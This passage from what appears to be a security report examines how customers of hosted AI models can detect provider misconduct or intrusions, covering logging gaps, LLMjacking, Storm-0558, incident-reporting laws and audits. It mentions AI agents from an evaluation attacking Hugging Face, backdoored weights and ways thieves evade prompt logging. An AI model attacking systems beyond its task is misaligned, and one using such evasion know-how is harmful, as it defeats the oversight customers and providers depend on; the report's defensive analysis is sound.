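These figures all come from the researchers' own experiments, not from commercial services. This is common in the field. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

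None of these methods can prove that the provider didn't copy a prompt. A zero-knowledge proof that a model turns x into y remains valid if the provider also saves x to disk, and recomputation still gives y. EVOLVE records which code changed the answer, but copying the prompt doesn't change the answer.

Some checks require the provider to keep more data. AFTUNE stores intermediate values that depend on the customer's text, and IMMACULATE keeps up to about a kilobyte per token until the deadline for requesting an audit has passed. Someone who obtained these records might reconstruct part of a prompt. A customer who wants both later audits and zero data retention would have to agree with the provider on how long to keep the records and who can read them.

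## Divided responsibility and how incidents are found

The provider and the customer can each assume that the other is carrying out the checks described so far. Cloud companies try to prevent this with a shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between them and their customers. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* describes the usual version, in which the provider monitors threats to the cloud itself and customers protect the data they put in it.

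This works well when each party can see the part it is responsible for. With hosted models, the customer often can't.

### How duties shift with the way of hosting

Microsoft divides an AI system into the platform that runs the model, the application that sends it prompts, and the way people use the results. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so the division of duties depends on which service the customer buys.

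A customer that rents machines and loads its own model has to secure the model, the data and the application. It can also observe a lot by recording every prompt at its own gateway and hashing the weights file every morning.

With a managed endpoint, the provider secures the serving software and the customer secures its data and access keys. Updates can be missed when they depend on both parties. For example, Google Cloud releases new versions of its ready-made containers and virtual machine images when it learns of a flaw, but the customer must make sure its services use them.

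A customer of a model API has fewer duties and sees even less of the system. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for everything from the infrastructure to the model's updates. It advises organisations to start with such products because using them requires the least security expertise, but customers who do so also give up most ways to notice a fault.

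An intermediary adds at least one more company. The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, includes intermediaries. It divides controls among cloud companies, model companies, companies that connect models to other services, application developers and customers. But a customer who uses a router to forward prompts to a model company may have a contract only with the router. If the model runs on a rented cloud, the customer may have no right to ask the model company or the cloud company for records.

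Incident response is divided the same way. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers respond to those on their own side. Google monitors its platform, while customers monitor their own applications and report incidents to Google where necessary.

The table applies this division to several incidents. "Nobody" means that no general duty exists, although a contract could create one.

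| Incident | Who can log it | Who can detect it | Who can investigate it | Who must tell the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief runs models with the customer's key | Provider, and the customer if it has turned logging on | Customer, or the provider if the use looks unusual | Customer, with the provider's help | Nobody |
| An intruder copies prompts on the provider's machines | Provider | Provider, or the customer if a planted secret turns up | Provider | Provider, if a contract or privacy law covers the data |
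| An intruder alters weights that the customer uploaded | Provider | Provider, or the customer if the answers change enough | Provider | Nobody, unless the change also exposes data |
| The provider substitutes a compressed model | Provider | Customer or an auditor, through output tests | Provider | Nobody |
| A supplier's weights contain a backdoor | Supplier, if it kept training records | Anyone who has the files, in some cases | Supplier and provider | Nobody |
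| A router sends prompts to an unexpected company | Router and that company | Customer, if a planted secret turns up | Router | Router, if a contract or privacy law covers the data |

Only the provider can investigate three of these six incidents, and it has no general duty to tell the customer what it finds in two of those three. The published divisions of responsibility also use broad terms such as "securing the platform", without specifying who should check that the weights in memory are still the ones the customer was promised.

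Google now prefers the term "shared fate", by which it means working more closely with customers as they secure their part of the cloud. Better default settings and advice would help with stolen keys but would not let customers see what happens on the provider's machines.

### What the services record

Even within its own area of responsibility, a customer usually has to turn on the most useful records. Amazon Bedrock can save every prompt and answer, along with the time, the caller's identity, the number of tokens and the name of the model. But AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this logging is off by default and that the customer has to supply the storage. The logging covers only calls to one of Bedrock's web addresses, bedrock-runtime, and not calls to a newer one, bedrock-mantle, so a customer who has turned it on may wrongly believe its record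 is complete.

Google Cloud's audit log, described in *Enable Data Access audit logs*, records who called a model and from which internet address, but not what they asked. A second log records the prompts and answers without the caller's identity or address. To find out which employee's account sent a particular prompt, an investigator has to match entries from the two logs, and the customer must have turned on both beforehand. Customers who use express mode, a simplified kind of access, get no audit log of their calls.

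Customers can also lose records by trying to save money. Google lets them log only a sample of requests, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*. If a customer logs 10%, a thief who makes one call has a 90% chance of leaving no copy of the prompt, and it takes 29 calls for the chance of at least one copy to reach 95%. The log also omits requests and answers that together exceed 10 megabytes, so a thief who submits a very long document may leave no copy of it even if the customer logs every request.

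Microsoft's cloud, Azure, does not save the basic record of calls to OpenAI's models until the customer creates a setting for it, and storing the record can cost extra, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. The record does not include the text of prompts and answers. To keep that text, the customer has to set up a separate gateway service, according to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*.

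| Service | Recorded automatically | Recorded if the customer turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Who called which model, for 90 days | Prompts, answers and token counts, except for calls through bedrock-mantle |
| Google's Agent Platform | Changes to settings, for 400 days | Who called which model, for 30 days unless the customer extends it; prompts and answers, in a separate log |
| Azure OpenAI | Usage figures and changes to settings, for about three months | Details of each call without its text; prompts and answers, through a separate gateway |

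Logged prompts and answers go into the customer's own storage, so the customer decides how long to keep them. But turning logging on after an incident doesn't recover earlier calls. A customer who learns in November of a theft in June may have neither the prompts nor the automatic record of who made the calls.

None of these logs can show that the promised model ran. Bedrock's entries contain the model's name, which AWS fills in, but no hash of the weights. Google's entries have a field for the model's version, but for Gemini models it often contains only "default". Google also offers some customers a log of staff access to their content, but Google writes this log too.

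Google already operates a tamper-proof log of prompts and answers, but its purpose is to monitor customers. To use three of Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, customers must agree to let Google send their prompts and answers to Anthropic in real time so that Anthropic can look for abuse. A similar log of the provider's own actions, which the provider could not edit, would give customers much better evidence than they have now.

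Changes in settings can also surprise customers who accept their share of responsibility. Securosis, a firm of security analysts, complained in 2026 that AWS had introduced an account-wide data retention setting without telling customers that they had a new setting to watch. A single command could apply it to every later request to the models concerned. The firm did not object to being responsible for the setting.

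### Stolen accounts and missing logs

An attacker who obtains a company's cloud key can run models at the company's expense, read its fine-tuning data or add poisoned examples to that data. The provider's machines work as intended throughout, and the attacker's calls carry a valid key.

The security firm Sysdig named this practice in *LLMjacking* (2024) and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The thieves it observed checked whether their victim had turned on prompt logging. This check is a useful warning sign because most employees have no reason to make it, but only a customer who monitors its account for both changes and queries would notice.

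Permiso, another security firm, found that missing logs also hinder investigation. It couldn't tell what thieves had used the models for, because the victims it helped had not turned on prompt logging. *When AI Gets Hijacked* (2024) describes how Permiso then exposed one of its own keys with logging on. Thieves used the key to make more than 75,000 calls in two days, mostly for sexual role-play. The bill would have shown the cost of these calls, but not content that could embarrass a company or get its account suspended.

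Investigators have particular trouble tracing requests made with API keys. In *Artificial authentication*, written for the security firm Red Canary, Graeber examined the logs of Azure's OpenAI service. The log identifies the user when a program signs in as a named user, but the identity field is empty when the program uses an API key. The log also hides the last part of the caller's internet address, leaving 256 possibilities. Thieves prefer API keys because they keep working until the owner replaces them.

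A customer can partly compensate for this by keeping the key in a digital vault and comparing the vault's log with the model's, as Graeber suggests. Every legitimate program fetches the key just before using it, so a successful call without a matching fetch probably came from someone with a copy. Both logs are off by default, and the method fails if the company's own programs keep the key between calls. The optional gateway makes the investigation easier by recording the full internet address and the first 8,192 bytes of each request.

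Cloud providers do some of the monitoring. AWS's GuardDuty looks for unusual activity across an account, and according to AWS it can flag a user who signs in from a new place and then removes a model's safety filters or changes where its training data comes from. An attacker who controls the account may also switch logging off. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* states that customers cannot disable the log of changes to settings, so Google's platform would still record that logging had been switched off.

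### Storm-0558

The best-documented case of a customer detecting an intrusion into its provider's service involved email rather than AI. In 2023 Storm-0558, a group linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May.

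The State Department noticed the intrusion a month later, on 15 June, and told Microsoft the next day. The department's security team had written an alert that compared each mailbox access with the usual pattern. The alert depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive licences, so the many customers without those licences could not have written the same alert.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported on the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised the company for failing to detect the theft of its key and relying on a customer to alert it. Microsoft had also published a likely explanation for the theft in September 2023 but did not correct it until March 2024.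 The Board could not determine how the group obtained the key.

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would include the detailed logs in its standard licences and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Board recommended that all cloud providers log every access to a customer's data, including their own, give the customer these logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months.

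By that standard, the prompt logs of the main AI services still fall short, because customers have to turn them on and pay for storage. Free logs would also help less with AI than they did with email. The State Department's log recorded each time anyone opened a mailbox. A model service logs calls to the model, so it would record a thief who forged a customer's credentials and ran a model, but not one who took over the host and copied prompts as they arrived, unless the provider also logged that access and the thief couldn't interfere with the log.

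### Two delays in 2026

Before victims are notified of an intrusion, someone has to detect it and then tell others. Logs help people detect intrusions sooner, while notification laws shorten only the delay between detection and notification.

AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days after it began. OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

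After a breach of a model library, users also need to know whether anyone changed the models. Those who recorded the hashes or checked the signatures of their downloads can find out for themselves, but customers who only call a model hosted by another company have to ask that company.

The interval was much longer when someone gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access began in June 2026, and the government received the report on 10 September, at least 72 days later. It isn't clear from those dates whether the operator was slow to notice or slow to report. A strict legal deadline for reporting would have helped only if the operator was slow to report.

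### Who has to report what

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but most were written for stolen data or interrupted services.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation in charge of the data tells the regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high; a company processing data for it tells that organisation | 72 hours for the regulator; otherwise "without undue delay" | A breach of personal data |
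| EU network security directive (NIS2) | Important companies, including cloud companies, tell a national authority, and where appropriate their users | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | A significant incident |
| EU financial resilience regulation (DORA) | Financial firms tell their regulator | Four hours after classing the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | A major incident in their information technology |
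| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's developer or seller tells a national authority | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, general models with systemic risk | The model's developer tells the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | A serious incident |
| California's breach law | A business tells the residents affected; a company holding data for another tells the owner | 30 days for residents; immediately for the owner | Theft of listed kinds of personal information |
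| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models tell the state's emergency office | 15 days | A critical safety incident, such as altered weights that lead to death or injury |

The EU is still phasing in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Suppose an intruder copies the contract from the earlier example while a model summarises it. The signatories' names are personal data, so the GDPR applies, and the model company has to tell its customer. If the contract contained only company names and prices, the GDPR would not apply, although the leak might do more damage. NIS2 could still apply if the incident was large enough.

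The provider could serve a 4-bit copy that refuses fewer dangerous requests without telling customers. Because no data has leaked and the service is still running, none of the laws in the table clearly requires a report unless somebody is seriously harmed. The same is true of a backdoor that has not yet been triggered. California's AI law mentions altered weights, but only when the alteration leads to death or injury, and the report goes to the state, not to customers.

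Most of these deadlines also start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never looks at its logs may never trigger them. Some laws, including the GDPR and NIS2, reduce this problem by requiring security measures as well as reports, but a regulator usually asks whether the measures were good enough only after it learns of an incident.

### What contracts and audit reports add

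A contract can cover what the law leaves out. The large cloud companies already promise in their standard data protection terms to tell customers without undue delay about security incidents that affect customer data. Like the laws, these terms cover data but not the model. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for notice of any change to the weights or their number format, an agreed tolerance ε for differences between promised and served answers, and access to the provider's records after an incident.

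The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include help during an incident, at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance. Contracts for important functions must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A firm could use that right to ask how its model provider controls changes to weights, but it would still need someone able to judge the answer.

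Most customers rely on an auditor's report. A common type, the SOC 2 Type 2 report, contains an accountant's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test a rule that two people must approve every change to the serving software, the auditor might examine a sample of changes. If 1% of changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change only 22% of the time. A change made by an intruder who bypassed the approval system would not appear in the list the auditor samples from.

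An auditor may also leave out the company's own suppliers, so a router's report can exclude the model companies behind it as long as the report discloses this. The report also usually lists tasks that customers must perform for the controls to work. A customer who reads only the auditor's conclusion could miss both the exclusion and the tasks. These reports are reasonable evidence that a company approves its changes, limits staff access and reviews its logs, but weak evidence about which weights were used to answer a particular prompt.

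Security standards have the same gap. None of the frameworks that Zhou and colleagues reviewed requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether they were billed for the right number of tokens. The frameworks cover model integrity only in a narrower sense. The supply-chain categories in the security foundation OWASP's widely used list of risks, MITRE's catalogue of attacks and the CSA's taxonomy of threats all concern malicious files and components, so they do not cover a provider that swaps one harmless model for a cheaper one. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned components, which also concerns attackers rather than the provider.

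Customers can't make up for this alone. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences against a dishonest provider, and customers can adopt only six of them by themselves. Five of those disguise or withhold parts of the prompt, and the sixth is model equality testing. Ten of the other 14 use cryptography or hardware, and all ten need the provider's cooperation.

### Whether providers have reason to look

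A pessimist could conclude that detection will fail because the provider can see evidence of an incident but has little reason to look for it. Investigating costs money, and finding an incident brings legal duties, bad publicity and lost customers. The customer suffers most of the harm but lacks the access needed to investigate. Microsoft's logging before 2023 fits this argument, since the company charged extra for the logs that exposed its own failure.

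A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Let c be the cost of looking, p the chance that there is an incident to find, D the cost of disclosing it promptly, L the larger loss if outsiders expose it later, and s the chance that they do. Assuming that the provider finds any incident it looks for, looking pays if

p(sL − D) > c.

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a provider $5 million and having it exposed later costs $50 million. If outsiders would expose 5% of incidents, the expected cost of exposure, sL, is only $2.5 million, and a provider that cares only about money does better not to look for incidents, even if looking is free. If outsiders would expose half, sL is $25 million, and with a one-in-ten chance of an incident, looking is worth up to $2 million.

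Reputation and liability raise L. A provider that banks and governments trust could lose far more than the value of one contract, and regulators can fine it for failing to disclose a breach as well as for poor security. But both depend on s, because nobody can sue over or publicise a breach that never comes to light. Even if each customer who runs output tests or plants secrets has only a small chance of catching a fault, together they therefore give the provider a reason to find it first.

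The provider should also look because it can detect incidents more easily than its customers can. One customer sees a few odd calls from an unfamiliar address, while the provider can see the same address using the keys of 40 customers. In the Storm-0558 case, the State Department supplied the first clue, and Microsoft then searched its whole service and identified the other victims, most of whom could not have found out alone. But Microsoft had the same view for years before that and did not notice that anyone had taken its key.

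Moore's experiment is less encouraging, since apparently none of the three hosting companies with intruders knew about them until his team called. Smaller companies may lack the staff to look, and a lack of staff needs a different remedy from unwillingness. Protected hardware may also prevent a willing provider from seeing an intruder. Even Anthropic, which had strong commercial reasons to find the bugs that degraded its models in 2025, took weeks to find them.

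The pessimist's argument is much stronger when the provider itself breaks the promise. A company that has secretly compressed a model already knows about the change, and its wide view of its customers only helps it recognise the ones who test. Reputation and liability can still deter it, but only to the extent that outsiders can detect the substitution. Unless a contract or a regulator requires the provider to supply better evidence, outsiders have to rely on the output tests that customers can run alone.
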